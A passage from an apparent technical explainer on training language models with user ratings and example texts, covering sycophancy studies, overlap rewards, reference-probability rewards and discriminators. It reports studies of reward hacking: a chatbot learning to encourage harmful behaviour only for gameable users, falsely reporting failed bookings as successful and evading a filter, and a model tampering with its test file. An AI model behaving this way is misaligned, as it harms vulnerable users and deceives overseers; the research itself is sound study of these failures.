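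The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot took the participant's side in only one of the two groups.

Participants who received the agreeable replies rated the replies' quality 9% to 15% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by 25% in the live chats and by more in the imagined conflicts. They were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live chats and by 21% and 28% in the other two experiments. Training on these participants' ratings would therefore favour the replies that made them less willing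 to reconcile.

Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, and they measured intentions immediately after a single exchange. All participants were in the United States. The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so the results don't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism.

A later rating might not correct this problem. In the shopping study, customers changed their ratings because someone told them that the television lacked the feature, but a user is unlikely to be told that an apology would have saved a friendship. Someone who leaves a conversation more certain of being right may still think a month later that the advice was excellent. A late rating is better informed only if the user has discovered the consequences by then and connects them with the advice.

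### Targeting the users who reward it

A generator can also learn to treat users differently according to how they rate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, using KTO in repeated rounds with new conversations each time. In one setting, the users discussed temptations such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Some users, whom the researchers call gameable, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour, and the others rewarded sound advice.

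Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from the conversation and encouraged the harmful behaviour only with them. This earns better ratings and is hard to notice. For example, sound advice might get a thumbs up from half of all users, while encouraging the harmful behaviour gets one from 90% of gameable users and 10% of the rest.

| Behaviour | Overall share of thumbs up |
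|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 50.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for the gameable 2% | 50.8% |

The model earns the highest reward by harming the minority of users who are gameable. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would see an unalarming gain of less than one percentage point. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained on a user population that was 2% gameable.

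In a second setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the users couldn't see. They tended to give negative ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. A thumbs down can therefore penalize a chatbot for honestly reporting bad news, even if it usually identifies a problem.

The researchers tried to prevent these behaviours in two ways. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up to three quarters of the examples, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York, which the filter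 was less likely to flag as harmful.

Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate all the users, including the gameable ones, and their ratings. In the main experiments, the users' descriptions indicated whether they were gullible, although the researchers report that the results hold without that information. The 2% result shows what training can do if such users exist and the generator can identify them, but not how common they are. The booking result needs fewer assumptions, because users can't judge an action they can't see.

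### How many late ratings are enough

Fast ratings are plentiful, but they measure what users expect to happen. Few users give late ratings, which are better informed when the consequences have become visible. Collecting more fast ratings doesn't solve this problem, because averaging removes chance variation but not the optimism that users share.

The shopping study suggests that a few late ratings may be enough to rank two chatbots. If we take its averages and spreads at face value, ten ratings of each chatbot after the outcome would rank the more honest one higher about 96% of the time. The first ratings slightly favoured the misleading chatbot, so collecting more of them would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Training a chatbot is much harder than ranking two, because it takes ratings of thousands of different answers. A site could therefore train on fast ratings and use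 a small number of late ones to decide whether to release the trained chatbot.

The site should ask a random sample of users for late ratings, because people who come back on their own to report how things went are likely to include many with a dramatic success or failure. The site could also use the sample to fit a surrogate index, which predicts the late rating from the fast one and the text. If users who got an optimistic answer tend to lower their rating later, the index can discount their first rating.

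Fast ratings are still reasonable to trust for things that users can check at once. A programmer who accepts one of Cursor's suggestions can read the code first, and someone who asks for a shorter email can see whether it is shorter. The foresight and hindsight values are then nearly equal, and waiting would only make the data older. But users can't check everything right away. A programmer can see that a suggestion fits the surrounding code but may not notice a bug that appears only under heavy use. Reddit readers can tell immediately whether a comment is funny but not whether it is true, which may be why the models trained with KARMA tended to become less accurate.

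A single answer can contain both kinds of content. Readers of the answer about the dripping tap know straight away whether the steps are clear, so an immediate vote is a good measure of the writing. They find out whether the steps work when they try the repair, so the site has to ask them about that afterwards.

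## Scoring outputs against existing examples

The example site has about 3,040 old answers that readers upvoted, and public forums hold millions of well-rated texts that people wrote. The site can reward its generator for writing answers that resemble these texts. A program can measure the resemblance as soon as an answer is finished, so the site doesn't have to wait for votes. But the method works only to the extent that answers resembling good ones are also good.

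### Imitating well-rated texts

The simplest method is to fine-tune the generator on the well-rated texts. Writing $p_{\text{ex}}(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of example texts, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim p_{\text{ex}}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)],$$

which makes the examples more probable. The ratings only decide which texts count as examples. Developers also filter the text for a language model's initial training this way. *Dolma* (2024), an open collection of three trillion tokens, leaves out Reddit comments with fewer than three votes, and the collection behind OpenAI's GPT-2 used votes too. Such a filter doesn't select purely for quality, since comments deep in a thread tend to get low scores wherever they appear.

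Around 1 April 2019, the discussion forum LessWrong ran an account called GPT2 as a joke. It replied to almost every new comment, using a model trained to imitate the forum's comments with high karma (LessWrong's name for votes). Its 131 comments got an average score of −4.4, and the moderators banned it. LessWrong's *April Fool's* page dates the thread "User GPT2 is Banned" to 2 April 2019.

The score is weak evidence against imitation, because voters were also reacting to the number of comments, and some suspected a person was writing them. Commenters pointed out that the account had posted too fast to learn anything from the votes it received. Even a day of votes would have added little to a model trained on the forum's whole archive. Several commenters suggested adding a second model to judge whether a comment looked human, an idea researchers have since tested with much better generators.

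A more careful experiment also found that imitating popular texts can backfire. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 highly rated stories from Reddit. A judging model then picked its stories over human ones less often than before the fine-tuning. The stories looked human at first but lost coherence and got stuck in loops. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each word from text that a person wrote, but when it writes alone, it has to continue its own text. A small slip then produces text unlike the examples it was trained on, and the errors build up.

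Imitation can also pass on an example's faults. Scott and Roberts argue that training a reward model on Reddit votes is safer than training directly on the site's text, because direct training can amplify hostile language. Their evidence comes from changing the prompts during reward training, so it applies only indirectly to imitation.

### Word overlap

The site can instead let the generator write its own answer and reward it for sharing words with a reference example. BLEU, a measure developed for machine translation, counts how many of the output's sequences of one, two, three and four words also occur in the reference. If $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences that match, the usual form is

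$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big).$$

The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and $e^{1 - r/c}$ otherwise, where $r$ and $c$ are the lengths of the reference and the output. Without it, an output of only a few words likely to appear in the reference would score well. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of each text, then takes the harmonic mean of the two results.

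Suppose the reference for the dripping tap is "Turn off the water, then replace the washer."

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the water, then replace the washer. | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Turn off the water and change the washer. | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Shut the valve and fit a new seal. | 0 | 0.13 |

The advice that would flood the kitchen gets the highest score, and a reasonable answer in different words gets almost nothing. But over thousands of examples, outputs that share more words with a good answer may be better on average, and that tendency is enough to make the score useful as a reward.

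### Amazon's ad headlines

Amazon tested overlap as a reward on headlines for its sellers' ads (Kanungo, Negi and Rajan, 2021, *Ad Headline Generation using Self-Critical Masked Language Model*). The researchers started with more than 500,000 ad campaigns and trained only on those that complied with Amazon's advertising policies. The model took the titles of the advertised products as input and first learned to imitate the campaigns' headlines.

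The researchers then trained it with a policy gradient, using the ROUGE-L overlap with the approved headline as the reward. For each campaign, the model wrote one headline $\hat{y}$ by random sampling and another $\hat{z}$ by always taking the most probable word. The update was proportional to

$$\big(r(\hat{y}) - r(\hat{z})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x),$$

so a sampled headline became more probable only if it overlapped with the approved one more than the model's default did. This is REINFORCE with the default headline's reward as the baseline.

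Crowd workers rated headlines without knowing who or what had written them. The ratings below are relative to those of the headlines sellers submitted.

| | Imitation only | Imitation, then ROUGE-L reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | +1.15% | +2.07% |
| Number rated correct and attractive | +1.22% | +6.53% |
| Number rated at least correct | +2.42% | +2.37% |
| Share with correct grammar | 98.12% | 98.13% |

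The imitation model had trained for the same number of passes over the data, so the reward probably caused the extra gain in attractive headlines. Correctness didn't improve. Both models beat the sellers on grammar, where only 93.14% of submitted headlines passed. A model can make fewer errors than the texts it learned to imitate because one seller's typing error rarely appears in another's headline. The model learns what the headlines have in common and leaves out most such errors.

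Kanungo and colleagues measured raters' opinions of the headlines, not whether shoppers clicked. In *COBART*, Kanungo, Das and colleagues tried to raise the click-through rate itself. They put control tokens before the text during fine-tuning, much as *Quark* marks texts with a token for their reward. They report that this gave the highest click-through rate of the methods they compared.

### BLEUBERI

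Headlines are short, and much of their wording comes from the products' names. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether word overlap could also guide a general-purpose chatbot. They took 889 prompts for which users of Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, had chosen between two replies. Language models wrote reference replies, and the researchers predicted that users would prefer the reply with the higher BLEU score. With five references per prompt, this prediction was right 74.2% of the time, compared with about 76% to 78% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply.

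The result depended on the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, but one from a very small Qwen model gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where two correct solutions can share few words.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model's BLEU score was lowest. The reward came from either BLEU or an eight-billion-parameter reward model. They also trained other copies to imitate the references used to compute BLEU. In the larger pool from which the prompts came, people wrote about half of the references. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, graded by another language model.

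| Model | Before | Imitation | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The Qwen models improved more when trained on BLEU scores against the references than when trained to imitate the references, perhaps because the BLEU training corrected the model's own text. The comparison isn't entirely even, since GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt while imitation used each reference once. Random rewards barely improved the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so overlap with the references accounted for some of the gain from BLEU. Training with the reward model improved both Qwen models more than BLEU did, but BLEU took as little as one forty-eighth of the time to compute.

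Chang and colleagues also had two people compare 120 pairs of outputs from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU and the other with a reward model. One person judged the BLEU version's output at least as good in 67.5% of pairs. The second did so in 52.5%, and so preferred the reward-model version's output in the other 47.5%. On tests of factual accuracy, the BLEU version did better than the alternatives on two sets of questions and matched the reward-model version on another.

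The BLEU-trained Qwen models also started many replies with "Certainly!" (27% for the larger model and 52% for the smaller), though fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. Chang and colleagues suspect that BLEU training amplified a tendency from the models' earlier training. One extra word hardly changes the BLEU score of a long reply, so the reward did little to discourage it.

### Closeness to rated examples

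BLEU treats every reference as equally good. If the examples have ratings, the site can give a new text the average of those ratings, weighted by how similar each example is:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i s_i R_i}{\sum_i s_i},$$

where $R_i$ is example $i$'s rating and $s_i$ is its similarity to the new text. With similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and ratings of 5, 2 and 4, the reward is $(4.5 + 1.6 + 1.2)/2.0 = 3.65$. The close example with a rating of 2 pulls the result down, so this method can learn from failures as well as successes.

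Developers usually measure similarity in meaning by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with related meanings near one another. This method gives credit to a paraphrase that BLEU would score poorly. It may also give credit to the incorrect advice to turn the water on, because that advice is about the same subject as the correct advice.

The formula considers only the proportions between similarities, so text unlike any of the examples can still earn a high reward. Similarities of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.03, for instance, would still give 3.65. The site can fix this by adding an imaginary example with a similarity of 1 and an average rating, say 3. The original text then scores 3.43 and the unfamiliar one 3.11, close to the average. Neither version of the formula can score a text above the best-rated example.

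This method is a reward model that needs no training, so late votes are easy to include. When an old answer gets an upvote, the site changes one number and the next reward reflects it. But the method can't learn which differences between texts matter to readers. Chang and colleagues found that BERTScore, which compares embeddings, worked about as well as BLEU as a training reward. Their references had no ratings, so they didn't test whether weighting references by rating helps.

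### Making a reference answer more probable

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reference answer is known, developers can reward the reasoning for making that answer more probable, without comparing any words. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The model writes reasoning $z$ about question $x$, the researchers append the reference answer $y^*$, and the reward is

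$$r(x, z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z).$$

Suppose that, after its reasoning, the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.3. VeriFree uses that probability as the reward. If the model instead wrote its own answer and a program checked for an exact match, the reward would be 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. The average reward is 0.3 either way, but VeriFree's updates are less noisy because its reward doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to sample.

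VeriFree also trains the model to write the reference answer, weighted by the probability the model gives that answer after its reasoning. Earlier methods used a constant weight, so if the correct answer was 6 apples, they would still train the model to write 6 after reasoning that ended with 7. VeriFree gives such a case little weight because 6 is improbable after that reasoning.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, VeriFree raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate model that judged each answer raised it to 65.9%. The researchers used only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. Adding equivalent correct answers to the training data helped slightly.

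This reward multiplies the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, so it becomes tiny for long answers. If every token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages the token probabilities instead. The average is also less sensitive to a single unlikely token. For tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the average that the reference gets without reasoning, so the model gets no extra reward for an answer that was easy to guess.

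When Yu and colleagues replaced the average with the product, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. Their own run of VeriFree reached 47.6%. They also compared rewards with human judgments of correctness. On general questions, a rule-based checker had an AUC of 0.61 and a trained judging model had 0.69, compared with about 0.90 for the averaged probability. This test used only 50 prompts from each of two datasets.

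*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of rewards that score outputs against existing examples, warns that these rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. It also warns that the same method gets different results in different papers depending on how they grade answers. *DARL* (2026) builds on the reference-probability reward but encourages more varied answers.

Poems are a harder test. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained Qwen models with two rewards based on the probability of an expert's poem. The best 7-billion-parameter version beat the expert's poem in 3.9% of comparisons, compared with 1.2% before training and 5.9% after plain imitation. The rewards were a log probability and a related measure, so the result doesn't show that RLPR's average would also do poorly. But the average may have a similar weakness, because much of a long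 text is predictable from its own earlier words, whatever reasoning came before. The example site's answers are more like poems than seven-token answers, since a question about a tap has many good replies.

### Training a discriminator

Unlike overlap and reference probability, a discriminator can score an answer to a question that no example answers. It is a second model trained to tell example texts from generated ones. Its loss is the cross-entropy used for reward models, with example texts labelled 1 and the generator's texts labelled 0. The generator's reward is $D(x, y)$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the text is an example.

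With unlimited data and equal numbers of both kinds of text, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x, y) = \frac{p_{\text{ex}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ex}}(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the examples answer the tap question with a list 60% of the time, and the generator does so 30% of the time. A list then scores $0.6/0.9 = 0.67$, so training makes lists more common. If the generator wrote lists 90% of the time, a list would score 0.4 and training would make lists less common. When the proportions match, every answer scores 0.5. A fixed reward model doesn't make this correction, because its score for a list doesn't depend on how often the generator writes one.

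A discriminator can keep a generator from drifting into unnatural text only if the discriminator keeps training. Xu and colleagues' headline scorer was a discriminator that used a summarization model's headlines as the generated texts. They trained it only once, so it couldn't learn to reject the unnatural headlines that it overrated. They reduced the problem by training the generator on both imitation and the scorer's reward, and adjusting the balance between the two during training.

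A discriminator can also rely on superficial features to tell outputs from existing examples. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short as it adapted. Results were better when another model first summarized each story's plot, style and tone, and the discriminator saw only the summary.

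*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that marking every expert text as good and every generated one as bad teaches a model to recognize style. To avoid this, the paper counts generated solutions as good if they reach the expert's answer, and adds expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples. The example site could likewise count its generator's upvoted answers as good and add deliberately corrupted copies of good answers to the bad examples.

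### The two directions of KL divergence

One commenter on the LessWrong thread connected the bot's trouble with the fact that KL divergence is not symmetric. The distance from the examples to the generator differs from the distance from the generator to the examples:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ex}}, \pi) = \sum_y p_{\text{ex}}(y) \log \frac{p_{\text{ex}}(y)}{\pi(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi, p_{\text{ex}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p_{\text{ex}}(y)}.$$

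Imitation minimizes the version on the left, which averages over what people write and becomes very large if the generator almost never produces something people often write. The version on the right averages over what the generator writes, so it becomes large if the generator often produces something people almost never would.

Suppose 49.5% of the examples are lists, 49.5% are paragraphs and 1% are garbled. One generator writes in both good forms but garbles 30% of its answers, while another writes almost only lists.

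| Generator | Lists | Paragraphs | Garbled | KL from examples to generator | KL from generator to examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Imitation gives the broad generator a better score than the narrow one, although almost a third of the broad generator's answers are useless. Scoring outputs against existing examples reverses the ranking. Readers of a site would probably also prefer the narrow generator, since they see only what it writes and don't notice the paragraphs it leaves out. A site that wants variety has more reason to care about those missing paragraphs.

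Imitation is easy because it requires only the generator's own probabilities for existing texts. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, p_{\text{ex}})$ is harder because it requires the probability that people would write each generated text, which is unknown. An optimal discriminator $D^*$ gives the ratio $p_{\text{ex}}/\pi$ without requiring this probability, since the ratio equals $D^*/(1 - D^*)$. If the reward is the log of this ratio, its average over the generator's texts is exactly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi, p_{\text{ex}})$.

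The KL divergence between two language models is straightforward to measure in both directions. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) measured one direction by sampling texts from a fine-tuned GPT-3 and scoring them with the original model, and also reported the reverse. It found that fine-tuning on summaries refined in response to feedback changed the model more than fine-tuning on human summaries, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

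Other discriminator rewards correspond to other distances between the generator's distribution and that of the examples. Damani and colleagues use $D$ itself as the reward because it stays between 0 and 1, which keeps the updates stable. Its average is largest when the two distributions match, and it falls short of that maximum by the same amount if the distributions are swapped.

Cai and colleagues even derive their discriminator from the imitation objective. They take the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, and ask which reward $r_\phi$ would make the examples most probable. The gradient is

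$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ex}}}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)]\Big),$$

which raises the score of examples and lowers that of generated texts, as training a discriminator does. A discriminator therefore punishes what people wouldn't write only if its reward has a suitable form. It has a further advantage over imitation whatever the form, because the generator trains on its own texts and can learn to recover from its own slips.

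### Learning from demonstrations with a discriminator

Cai and colleagues mention highly upvoted Stack Exchange answers as one source of examples, though they tested their method, RARO, on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics and poetry. RARO uses one language model as both generator and critic. The generator reasons and writes an answer. The critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks which one is the expert's or declares a tie. The generator earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and both earn a partial reward for a tie.

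| Method | Puzzles solved, 1.5B model | Mathematics accuracy, 7B model | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Imitation | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from checking answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On the puzzles, the critic was nearly as useful as a program that checked the answers. The gap was larger in mathematics, where spotting a wrong answer can be as hard as solving the problem. The poetry result is the most relevant to a site with user ratings, since no program can check a poem. However, the favorable judgments came from another model, GPT-5, so they don't show that readers would like the poems.

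On a smaller mathematics model, RARO lost most or all of its advantage over other methods when it lacked either the tie option or a stock of past answers to stop the critic from forgetting old tricks. The critic is also useful after training. When it judged a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each problem, that model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. In 2019, a LessWrong commenter had imagined a similar method, in which a second model would choose from fifty drafts of each reply and post the one that sounded least like GPT.

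Damani and colleagues' method, VARL, multiplies a discriminator's score by another reward. For stories, a judging model assesses whether the new story is better than a human one, and the discriminator assesses whether it could pass as human. VARL raised the share of stories preferred to human ones from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. The researchers tested with a different judge from the one used in training, so VARL's gain isn't only due to fitting one judge's preferences.

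They also gave a model number puzzles and let it edit the file that tested its solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to tamper with the test. Adding a KL penalty towards an imitation-trained model barely helped, because a rigged file can share most of its tokens with a legitimate one. The model still cheated in over 96% of cases. With VARL, cheating appeared briefly and then fell to about 1%, while the share of puzzles truly solved rose from 20% to 60%. This worked even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. Once cheating became far more common in the model's outputs than in the demonstrations, it was a reliable sign of generated text.

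### What resemblance misses

The same mechanism also penalizes good ideas that are rare in the examples. If the generator starts suggesting a quick way to stop the tap that readers would love, and does so in 10% of its answers when only 0.1% of the examples mention it, an ideal discriminator gives those answers a score of about 0.01. Overlap measures would also score them low. A generator trained only on resemblance can become more consistent than the people it learned from, as Amazon's did, but the reward doesn't favor improvements that are absent from those people's writing.

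A word-for-word copy of the reference gets perfect BLEU and ROUGE-L scores, and a copy of the top-rated example scores very well on weighted similarity. If the site trains repeatedly on the same 3,040 questions, the generator may memorize their answers and learn little about answering new ones. To detect this, the site can keep some questions out of training and check whether the reward rises on those too. It can also measure overlap among the generator's outputs. *Beyond Quality* (2025) trains a model to write several headlines for the same ad, using a reward that includes variety. It measures repetition with BLEU between the headlines, where lower is better.

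Examples also reflect the conditions in which people rated them. A popular answer about which phone to buy, written two years ago, recommends phones from that time. Some examples got their votes because of a famous author or a good position on the page, but a discriminator will still reward their style. Old ratings cause similar problems for a reward model, but it can at least learn what readers dislike from low-rated answers. A set containing only successes doesn't show what made them succeed.

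### Combining examples with ratings

Examples are most useful where a good text has a recognizable form and ratings would add little. A new site with no votes can begin by imitating well-rated answers from elsewhere. Examples also work well for questions with one short answer and for qualities visible in the text, such as grammar, format and natural phrasing. Ratings are needed where readers disagree with the experts, where tastes change, or where the generator already writes better than its examples. AdLlama outperformed a model that only imitated ads, which is evidence that reactions can add something good examples lack.

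The two kinds of reward make different mistakes, so combining them can help. Chang and colleagues put BLEU and a reward model's score on the same scale and averaged them. The average matched human judgments more often than either score alone, even with a single reference per prompt. But in an average, a very high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other. In Damani and colleagues' tampering experiment, adding the two rewards worked worse than multiplying them, because a solution that passed a rigged test could still receive the reward for passing.

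On the example site, multiplication would change how the generator treats the joke about the tap. The reward model predicts a 2% chance of an upvote for a paragraph, 5% for a list and 13% for the joke. Suppose a plumber's collection of good answers is 40% paragraphs, 59% lists and 1% jokes.

| | Paragraph | List | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's share at the start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Discriminator's score | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
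| Predicted upvote chance times this score | 0.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Generator's share once training settles | 1% | 93% | 6% |

Training first favours the list. As lists become more common, their discriminator score falls, and training settles when all three products are equal. If the reward model was wrong and readers upvote the joke only 2% of the time, the site ends up with an upvote rate of 4.8%, compared with 2.9% at the start and 2.2% after strong optimization of the reward model alone. But if readers do upvote the joke 13% of the time, scoring against the examples holds the site to 5.4% when it could have had 12.6%.

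VARL's rewards came from automatic tests and a judging model, and Damani and colleagues leave less reliable rewards to future work. A reward model trained on votes is less reliable, so the site would need to check the combination against mature votes. The site could also use those votes to keep the examples current, adding newly upvoted answers each week and retiring the oldest. If readers do like the joke, its share of the examples will grow. The late ratings then change the examples the generator should resemble, while each new answer still gets its reward immediately.
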